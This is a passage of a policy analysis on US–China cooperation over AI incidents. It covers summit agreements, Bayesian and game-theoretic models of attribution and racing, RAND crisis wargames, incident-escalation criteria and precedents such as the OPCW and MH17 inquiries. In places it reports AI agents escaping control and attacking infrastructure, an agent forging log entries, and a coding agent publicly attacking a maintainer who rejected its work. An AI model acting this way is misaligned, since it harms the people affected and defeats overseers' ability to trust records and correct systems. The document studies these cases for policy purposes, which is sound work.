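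The two governments also differ about where any rules should come from. Trump has ruled out global regulation, while the Chinese government wants the United Nations to have the central role. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN, he answered that China had always wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, and was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Guo called the bilateral dialogue an important path towards good uses of AI worldwide.

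It was unclear whether the channel existed yet. In the CCTV feature of 5 October, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood it was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes wrote that the governments were still setting it up and had not said publicly who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

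Commentators often compare the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow created after the Cuban missile crisis. American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum on the hotline in June 1963, and the line was working by August. Two months after the September summit, the AI channel had no published terms. Officials may have made arrangements in private, and Rudd may have known about them. But the companies that would have to report incidents, and the researchers who might notice them first, could not plan around unpublished rules.

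### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. They also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran in that hour. Three days earlier, the American government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

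The best-known result concerns military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained this promise. Xinhua's English account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, but they are much more general and do not mention the armed forces.

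Bessent described the promise in two ways. He said humans had to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover an AI system choosing a target for a single drone. He also said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might not cover that case. Neither statement specifies what counts as being involved. In CNN's story about the merchant ship, a human analyst had been involved from the start and had believed the chatbot. A second person prevented the mistake by checking the report.

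The Lima promise of 2024 was narrower but rests on better evidence, because China and the United States have both described it publicly, though American and Chinese accounts differ a little. The Los Angeles Times says that both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. CCTV says that humans would keep control over the decision to use them. Under CCTV's description, either country could still use AI to analyse a radar warning, provided that a person decided whether to fire. Since accounts can differ even for a promise that both sides acknowledge, a promise known only from one American official's television interview is not much to rely on.

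Trump also told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have some limits on AI, at least minimal ones. Asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026). UDN reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. In the same week he had promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He may see no contradiction between supporting minimal limits and opposing heavy ones, but a Chinese official trying to judge how worried he was about AI could have drawn very different conclusions from these statements.

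It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November an opinion article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next session as scheduled for that month, and called the September agreement a good first step. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the session, because the September texts promised only an "exchange" and Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump's answer to NBC makes it unlikely that the presidents agreed on a threshold for the channel.

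### Did the incidents bring the two sides together?

Xi had shown interest in an emergency channel in 2023, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack therefore cannot have prompted the talks, but it may have influenced what the governments wanted to discuss. In September Bessent listed uncontrollable agents as a possible subject, a few weeks after Wang Lihong described the same danger in Beijing. Both governments could also have taken the subject from years of warnings by researchers, or from China's rules on agents.

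The evidence is stronger for Mythos. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the dialogue but changed its mind soon after the model appeared, and officials gave the model as the reason. However, this account comes from one newspaper and relies partly on unnamed officials, who were about to travel to a summit and had good reason to present their plans as a response to something important.

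The summits themselves explain much of why the two governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expected to meet again in December, so their staffs regularly needed new results to announce. Xinhua's list of eight results from September puts AI seventh, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. At the same summit, the governments promised to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication and put new boards of trade and investment to work. The AI channel was another result of this kind, and it was easy to agree to because, like the Chernobyl conventions, it didn't require either side to change how it ran its own industry.

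Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests another motive in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions. If so, the American side agreed to talk partly because it felt secure, and its support could weaken if Chinese companies caught up, even though a closer race might make the risks worse. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, but he still thought talking could help each government understand the risks, according to VOA.

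Ordinary diplomacy therefore explains much of the timing and form of what the two governments agreed. Both sides were also alarmed, but mostly about each other. China's security minister feared American models, and the American Treasury secretary feared Chinese ones. Chinese state media feared that an American slowdown was a plan to keep China behind. A government can have these fears without thinking that its own most advanced systems are dangerous, and limits on AI development would require both governments to think that.

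The fear of agents that nobody can control is the one Washington and Beijing come closest to sharing. Officials in both countries have cited it, and a Chinese government newspaper accepted the American explanation of the attack that best illustrates it. The two governments have not agreed on how to respond. Chinese regulators want stricter rules for developers at home, while Bessent wants to compare methods of testing models before release. These responses could be compatible, though China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing nor agents. Chan has argued elsewhere that China will take meaningful action only once it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, as it did with climate policy. China's rules on agents suggest that it has begun to see AI safety this way.

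Trump and Xi each know that the other has called for some control over AI, because both have done so publicly. But each has reason to doubt that the other means it. Chinese officials heard Trump promise minimal limits and reject regulation within days of each other, while his government was tightening chip controls. American officials remember the Chinese delegates in Geneva, and in September a Chinese minister warned about dangerous AI in the same week that the foreign ministry dismissed such warnings as fearmongering.

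## Why the same evidence can leave two states further apart

More evidence may not settle the doubts that Washington and Beijing have about each other, because two governments can study the same evidence, reason correctly and disagree more than they did before. They can also agree in private but fail to act together, or agree completely about a danger and keep racing towards it.

### One set of logs, two conclusions

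Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, so a 70% belief becomes odds of 7 to 3:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 multiplies the claim's odds by four, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent from a laboratory in State 1 wipes the computers of a port in State 2. State 1's leaders think there is a 70% chance that nobody ordered it, since one of their own agencies might have acted without telling them. State 2's leaders put the chance at 30%. The laboratory then publishes logs that show the agent acting on its own.

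State 1's leaders think there was an 80% chance of seeing such logs if nobody gave an order and a 20% chance if somebody did, because a forgery would need the silence of dozens of engineers. State 2's leaders think that a laboratory which had really lost control of an agent would often keep its logs to itself, so they put the chance of publication at 40%. A government that had ordered an attack would have prepared a cover story, and in that case they put the chance at 80%. The logs therefore have a likelihood ratio of 4 for State 1 and 1/2 for State 2:

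State 1: 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, or about 90%

State 2: 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14, or about 18%

The two governments were 40 percentage points apart before the laboratory published anything, and now they are more than 70 apart. Next, inspectors from both states examine the laboratory's computers together and find no sign of an order. Both governments think this result 20 times likelier if nobody gave one:

State 1: 28/3 × 20 = 560/3, or about 99%

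State 2: 3/14 × 20 = 30/7, or about 81%

The inspection has helped, but less than it appears from the percentages. State 1 now puts the chance that somebody ordered the attack at about 1 in 190, while State 2 still puts it at nearly 1 in 5. The ratio between their odds is the same as when the inspectors arrived, because both states multiplied their odds by the same number.

The logs also left State 2 less convinced after the inspection. Without them, the same inspection would have brought its estimate to about 90%. An honest disclosure can therefore make a suspicious rival harder to convince later. This is a weak reason for secrecy, because other countries may read the logs as State 1 does, and State 2 might never have agreed to an inspection if the laboratory had published nothing.

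State 2's conclusion depends on its guesses about how honest and dishonest laboratories behave, and those guesses are defensible. The Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was detailed and mostly accurate, but false about the crucial point, the outbreak's cause. Bullock, who studied how political partisans respond to new information, found that people who follow Bayes' rule need not agree more as they learn, so their continued disagreement is not clear evidence of bias. He adds that most partisans do not follow the rule, although they come surprisingly close. Officials may well be biased too, but a rival cannot prove it just by showing that the evidence did not persuade them.

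### Why more evidence may not settle it

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this kind of disagreement may last forever between two people who watch the same evidence accumulate, if they are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth some chance will eventually learn it from enough informative evidence, so the two should end up agreeing however differently they started. His conclusion depends on both people knowing how the evidence relates to the truth.

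Their simplest example can be illustrated with two forensic analysts who run a tool on an enormous number of digital traces. Each reading points either to an accident or to an order. The first analyst is almost sure that the tool is right 70% of the time, and the second is almost sure that it is right 75% of the time. Each also allows a tiny chance that the tool is worthless, in which case any mixture of readings could turn up.

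Suppose 70% of the readings point to an accident. That is exactly what the first analyst expected a working tool to produce after an accident, so they become certain that it was one. The second analyst expected 75% after an accident or 25% after an order. Since 70% matches neither, they decide that the tool is worthless and return to their initial belief. If one analyst initially put the probability of an accident at one third and the other at two thirds, they will end up at least a third apart whatever the readings are. Before seeing any readings, each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

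The two figures can be much closer than 70% and 75%, as long as each analyst's margin of error is smaller than the difference between the figures. The doubt about the tool can also be arbitrarily small.

More evidence of the same kind can even weaken a conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for nuclear residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if the inspectors find it everywhere they look, they will start to suspect their instruments or the local geology. A government that received thousands of spotless logs from a rival might similarly start to doubt the logs.

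Much of this may not apply to a real incident. The permanent gap appears only with unlimited evidence, and the same paper proves that people who are nearly sure how to read the evidence will first come close to agreeing for a long time. Their beliefs can still end up apart if they think large departures from the expected readings are merely rare, but will converge if they think such departures are extraordinarily improbable, as they would be under a bell curve.

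An incident leaves limited evidence, so governments would be lucky to reach even the long stretch of near-agreement. But if they disagree about whether an instrument is reliable, collecting more readings from it still will not end the dispute. This may be one reason American intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

### When private agreement is not enough

Suppose the inspection goes better than in the example, and both governments privately conclude that AI agents are escaping control. They may still do nothing if each benefits from acting only when the other acts too. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how hard it can be for two players to act together on what they both know.

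His players are abstract, but two governments, State 1 and State 2, can stand in for them. If the danger is real and both pause AI training, each gains 10. If only one pauses, it loses 15 and the other gains nothing. It is more likely that there is no danger, in which case both do best by carrying on. Only State 1 can tell whether the danger is real. When it is, State 1's computer automatically sends a warning to State 2, whose computer automatically replies. State 1's computer then acknowledges the reply, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing, so the exchange averages about a hundred messages.

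Neither government should pause, even after so many confirmations. If State 2 receives no warning, there is probably no danger, so it carries on. Suppose State 1 has sent a warning and heard nothing back. Either the warning or the reply was lost. The warning is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.25%, because the reply could be lost only if the warning had arrived. If State 2 never received the warning, it will carry on, and State 1 would lose 15 by pausing. Even if State 1 assumes that State 2 will pause whenever the warning arrived, it can expect to lose about 2.6 by pausing, so State 1 carries on too.

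State 2 is in much the same position if it replies and hears nothing back. Its reply probably went missing, which would leave State 1 in the position just described. State 1 would then carry on, so State 2 carries on too. The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a thousand. Both governments know that the danger is real, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers, but they never pause because they don't have common knowledge.

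Real officials do not reason through a hundred steps, and most would feel sure enough after two or three confirmations. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. For governments, a missing message is a less likely obstacle than one that arrives but leaves doubt about whether anyone senior has accepted it. American delegates in Geneva thought they had heard Chinese officials admit to the Volt Typhoon intrusions, but Beijing went on denying them in public.

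A third party can remove much of the difficulty. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs each player separately, so neither has to wonder whether its own warning arrived. The players can then coordinate if the mediator's messages are reliable enough given the payoffs. With the payoffs above, a state that receives a notice does better by pausing if it expects the other to pause on receiving one and each notice has less than a 40% chance of being lost. A public joint statement would serve the same purpose. Either would show that both states had received the warning, but not that both intended to act on it.

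### Agreeing about the danger and racing anyway

In Rubinstein's game, both sides want to pause if the other will, but rivals in a race for artificial general intelligence might prefer winning to a mutual pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the race model described earlier, implies that two states could agree on every fact about an incident and still deploy just as early as before.

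An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, worth 50, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each state. A state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, which is −70. A state that lets its rival deploy first can expect −100, since it shares the catastrophe but not the prize. Going first is therefore better by 30. If an incident convinces both states that the loss would be 1,000, the figures become −170 and −200, and going first is still better by 30.

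The paper calls this the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the earlier notation, with nothing left for the loser, the prize *V* lies in this region when

*I* / *π* < *V* < (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With the numbers above, that is any prize between 12.5 and 137.5. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, and doubling the harm raises it to 262.5.

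For a state that thinks itself safer than its rival, going first pays when

*V* > (*I* − *D*(*π*ₛ − *π*ᵣ)) / *π*ₛ

where *π*ₛ is the chance that its own system would be safe and *π*ᵣ the chance that its rival's would. Suppose each state gives its own system an 80% chance and its rival's 70%. Going first is now better by 80 rather than by 30, and if the cost of a catastrophe doubles it is better by 130. The paper concludes that a warning shot is unlikely to be decisive unless it leads governments to change what they stand to win or lose.

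Most of this follows from what the model assumes about a state that holds back. Its rival is certain to deploy, at the same moment and with the same chance of safety, so holding back prevents nothing. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that otherwise nobody deploys and nobody gains or loses. Holding back is then better when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D* > *πV* − *I*

The harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. With the original numbers, where both systems are equally safe, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 70% likely to go ahead. If an incident doubles its estimate of that harm, the threshold rises to 85%. A warning shot can therefore encourage restraint, but only if each state believes the other might hold back too.

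The paper's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Whether AI is similar depends on whether anyone can refrain from deploying it without a rival deploying it instead.

Delay might also make the technology safer. In the model, a safe system becomes more likely with more research time, but the model compares leading and following at a single moment. Suppose another year of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16%. A state that waited for that year and lost the entire prize to its rival would expect −80, which is worse than the −70 from deploying at once. But if the payoff from a catastrophe were −1,000, waiting would give −160 and deploying at once −170, so the state should wait.

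The assumption that the winner takes everything matters too. If the loser were sure of half the prize, neither state would gain anything by going first. The paper calculates how large the loser's share must be for states to wait as long as an impartial planner would want, which is about 48% with the numbers above. But a state would find it hard to believe such a promise from a rival that was about to become dominant. The paper also suggests that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, but nobody has the authority to enforce this between two great powers.

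States have options other than deploying or waiting, and some are worse than either. Generous and colleagues warn that a lead of several months in AI could provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. Fear of a catastrophe might make such a strike more likely, but the model cannot show this effect.

Other models, with different assumptions, give more hopeful results. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organization, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. According to the race model's paper, their result applies to the choice before a race begins, whereas the players in the race model are already racing. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that cumulative risks from AI's misuse, misalignment or spread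 could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

These models differ mainly over whether states can still choose restraint, and mathematics cannot settle that. The race model's paper points out that the United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of disaster. This fits the paper's theory, but both countries would also have accelerated if their leaders had not believed the researchers.

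### What players did when they did not know who had attacked

Exercises suggest how officials might behave, but they are much weaker evidence than a real crisis would be. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the organization has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. One scenario, "Robot Insurgency", deals with uncertainty about whether a state, a group or an AI was behind an attack.

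*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the roughly 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of people with government experience. Each group spent two hours playing a committee of senior officials who advise the president, with a facilitator as the national security adviser.

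The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players were not told who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems everywhere and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

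In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had gone rogue, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The players recognized that a government can hardly mobilize against another country while sharing emergency plans with it.

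The players found a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they moved towards more aggressive action. They asked for better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted options for deterring China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

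Because of this, a remaining doubt of one in five, like State 2's after the joint inspection, can be enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose State 2 thinks it six times worse to open its networks to an attacker than to turn away an innocent partner. It should then cooperate only if it is at least 86% sure that nobody ordered the attack. It is only 81% sure, so it will refuse even though it thinks State 1 is probably telling the truth. It would have agreed on the basis of the inspection alone, which would have made it 90% sure.

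Once the players knew that rogue agents were responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They thought it would help to have a back channel to Beijing already in place for such a threat. This is encouraging, because they had just been discussing war with China. However, the scenario presented the attribution as a confirmed fact. In a real crisis, American officials would have to reach that conclusion themselves and then persuade Beijing of it, or Beijing would have to persuade them. The exercise didn't test that persuasion, because the groups represented only the American side.

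The report also summarizes what notetakers heard rather than counting how many players favoured each option, and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. For both reasons, the results are a poor guide to how often a real committee would choose restraint.

Predd, Chessen and Smith's report (2025), also titled *Infinite Potential*, covers a different scenario, called "Two Moonshots". Players who thought that artificial general intelligence would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others defined the technology differently and thought there was more time. Officials in the same government may therefore disagree about whether the winner takes everything, which is the assumption the race model depends on most.

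Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on a larger set of games, 43 sessions of an exercise called Intelligence Rising that they ran over four years. They repeatedly saw AI races destabilize the simulated world, and they think international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe in it. These are the facilitators' impressions, and whoever writes a game's rules partly decides how much its players race. RAND plans further runs of Robot Insurgency in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly. Those runs could show whether better attribution changes what an American committee recommends. But testing whether two governments would believe the same attribution would require a second team playing Beijing, with its own evidence and reasons for doubt.

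## Proposals for agreeing in advance what counts and who investigates

Two governments may find it easier to agree on rules for AI incidents before they know which of them an incident will embarrass. Most proposals concern shared definitions, notification or investigation. Some add a trigger that would commit the governments to act on what they learn.

### Which incidents count

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

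1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its trained parameters get out, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
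5. What kind of harm has occurred, and was it "severe" or "catastrophic"?
6. Does containing the harm require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

If the answer at the third step is yes, the assessor marks the incident "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt. This step follows the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The assessor also escalates incidents that cause severe harm across borders. A near miss is usually marked "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help, and the assessor discards the rest.

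Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and escalated five. The easiest case was the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, which qualified at the third step. The other four were Russian-funded influence operations, a network of websites that fed Russian propaganda into AI training data, sexualized deepfakes made with the model Grok, and psychological harm among chatbot users.

The last two cases were hard to judge. Users made about 6,700 of the deepfakes an hour at the peak, but a single image might count as only moderately harmful. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and no single conversation marked the start of the problem. Both cases qualified only because the fourth step let the assessors add up many small harms. Even then, neither reached "severe" in any one category under the scale's numerical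 descriptions, so the decision to escalate depended partly on judgment. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might decide differently, and American and Chinese officials probably would in some cases.

Two incidents led only to an alert. One was an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, the only test case about loss of control, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

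They discarded the remaining three. One was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped to detect the danger in that case, but did not cause it. The other two cases matter more for rival states. Indian police had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed at the first step. A government that disputes the cause of an incident could try to stop the process at that step too. The case of Israel's military targeting systems failed at the second step. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own but respect those in existing law, so an accident between two armed forces might never reach the later steps.

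The criteria ignore intent, because assessors can rarely establish it early on. The rules on epidemics likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This should help rivals, because two governments could agree that an incident had crossed the threshold while still disputing whether anyone had ordered it.

Definitions mostly help with the second and fifth of the six questions. They set out what a company or government should disclose and record in advance which kinds of event both sides consider serious. But Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that loss of control has no generally agreed definition. He borrows one from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research. That definition applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual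 Distrust*, suggests that China and the United States use the same report's risk categories as a common vocabulary. Xiao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the idea has at least some support on the Chinese side.

### Telling the other side

A shared definition is of little use to a government that never hears about the incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum for the two countries. Their paper comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and gives the forum four functions:

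- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

Notification would help with the second question, disclosure. A review afterwards might help establish what caused the incident and what it showed about the future. The review could also help with the sixth question, because each side would hear directly what the other had concluded. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could carry the notices, but the two governments have published no definitions or review procedure for it.

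The precedent is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid dangerous encounters. Godek and Elmgren conclude from its history that the two governments can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

The agreement's record is mixed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and three years of maritime talks had given them no way to settle the matter. The talks have also stopped when relations were bad. The South China Morning Post dates their suspension to 2022, the year Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, an official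 American account by Clark, reports that a meeting in Honolulu was the first since December 2021. The two sides kept the agreement for more than 25 years, but for over two of those years, when they might have needed the talks, they held none.

Hotlines have failed in the same way. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh's earlier preview of the IAPS research, reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan collision. A separate line between the two defence establishments requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not use it in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

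Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, supports a hotline for AI even though he accepts that China has often ignored existing hotlines. He thinks the two countries need to develop a habit of using them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1963. He also suggests copying for AI the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on communicating about nuclear accidents. The US-China defence hotline reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack and America's top general reassured his counterpart. But most crisis calls are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often they help.

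Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge of the line and keep it in use with routine exchanges. Calls would cover technical facts and not accusations, which should make them easier to answer. Incidents that one government blames on the other would go through other channels. This division is sensible but hard to apply in the first hours, when a government with an intruder in its network doesn't yet know whether the other state attacked it or lost control of an AI agent.

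A written notice could avoid part of the problem, because it does not need anyone to answer a call. The sender could also copy it to a third party, just as the Chernobyl conventions require a state to inform the IAEA as well as its neighbours. Even if the rival ignored the notice, the sender could later prove what it had disclosed and when.

Governments also need to hear about incidents from their own companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Gomez and colleagues explain that voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough because developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting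 is weak in both countries, but would start on the channel now because it will take time to build. The two countries can work on domestic reporting and the channel at the same time, provided that neither treats a lack of notifications as evidence that nothing has happened.

Triolo expects the threshold for sending a notice to cover an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without authorization. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet some of the suggested thresholds but not others.

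| Suggested test | Would the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|
| The developer loses control of a model (Gomez and colleagues) | Probably |
| An agent enters systems in either country without authorization (Triolo, in VOA) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan, in VOA) | Probably not |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Probably not |
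| Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Gruetzemacher) | No |

If the American and Chinese governments each adopted a different one of these tests in good faith, they could disagree about whether the best-documented AI event of 2026 counted as an incident.

### Preserving evidence and letting outsiders see it

Investigators can only examine records that were kept. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on unofficial talks in which American and Chinese experts discussed accidents with military AI. The other side would normally assume that such an accident was intentional, and a country could prove otherwise only if it had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. An official said this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had perhaps expected to discuss broad principles.

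The useful records for an AI agent are its instructions, commands, written reasoning and exact model version. A developer could keep these and immediately send an outside body a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so altering the file changes the hash. Investigators could then check that they had received the original records. The hashes would not show whether the original records were accurate, which matters if the agents can forge entries, as some of OpenAI's did. They also would not force anyone to hand over the files.

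Access to evidence is the harder problem. Simon could not get the agents' full transcripts from the 2026 incidents, so he relied on published accounts. He warns that others had already selected, summarized and in places redacted what he could read. Under a standing arrangement, governments would decide beforehand who could read such transcripts, how quickly, and what the developer could remove, and they would also need someone to read them. Wilkinson and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to have a formal role in responding to crises, funded in advance. But a national institute works for one of the rivals, so its findings may not persuade the other, whereas an inspection trusted by both sides can sway even a suspicious government.

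These measures would help most with the third and fourth questions, on cause and responsibility. Two international investigations, into chemical attacks in Syria and the loss of a passenger plane over Ukraine, show how much effect good answers to those questions can have when a powerful state dislikes them.

### Syria: investigators who lost their mandate

Starting in 2014, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, sent fact-finders to investigate reported attacks in Syria. They could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. In August 2015 the United Nations Security Council, including the Syrian government's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

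By October 2017 the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. The most serious was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, which killed dozens of people. Part of the evidence came from an earlier disarmament deal, under which Syria had handed over its declared chemical stockpile in 2013 and 2014. Laboratories compared ingredients from that stockpile with traces from the town and found a distinctive match. An AI agreement could make similar comparisons possible if developers deposited identifying information about their models before any incident.

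Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and could not vouch for how others had handled the samples. The investigators had indeed not visited, because they considered it too dangerous. But Russia had first vetoed the renewal of their mandate two days before they delivered their report. It cast two more vetoes in November, and the mechanism closed.

The same thing could easily happen to an AI investigation under the Security Council, where either the United States or China could use its veto to end an inquiry into its own laboratories. The OPCW's members, none of which has a veto there, got around the Russian vetoes in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organization name culprits itself. A new OPCW team later blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including one on Douma in 2018. The Syrian government never accepted these findings. It fell in December 2024,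 and its successor let OPCW inspectors in.

### MH17: findings that Russia rejects

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Most of the victims were Dutch, and the Netherlands led two separate investigations. The Dutch Safety Board followed international rules for air accident investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. It concluded in 2015 that the warhead of a Buk anti-aircraft missile had brought the plane down. A criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade.

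This separation resembles the original arrangement in Syria, where fact-finders investigated the weapon and the joint mechanism identified the culprit. It is a useful model for AI because a government may accept that an agent acted without instruction long before it accepts any blame. In the MH17 case, though, Russia disputed both the weapon and the culprit. Its military first pointed to a Ukrainian fighter jet, and the company that makes Buk missiles later argued that one had been fired from an area it said Ukraine controlled. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a proposed UN tribunal.

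Investigators could still manage without Russian cooperation because they had wreckage, intercepted telephone calls, and photographs of the launcher that local people had posted online. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. In 2025 the council of the UN's aviation agency found that Russia had broken international air law, and the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. Russia rejects all three decisions. It has complained that Ukraine, which it considers another suspect, took part in the criminal investigation while Russia did not.

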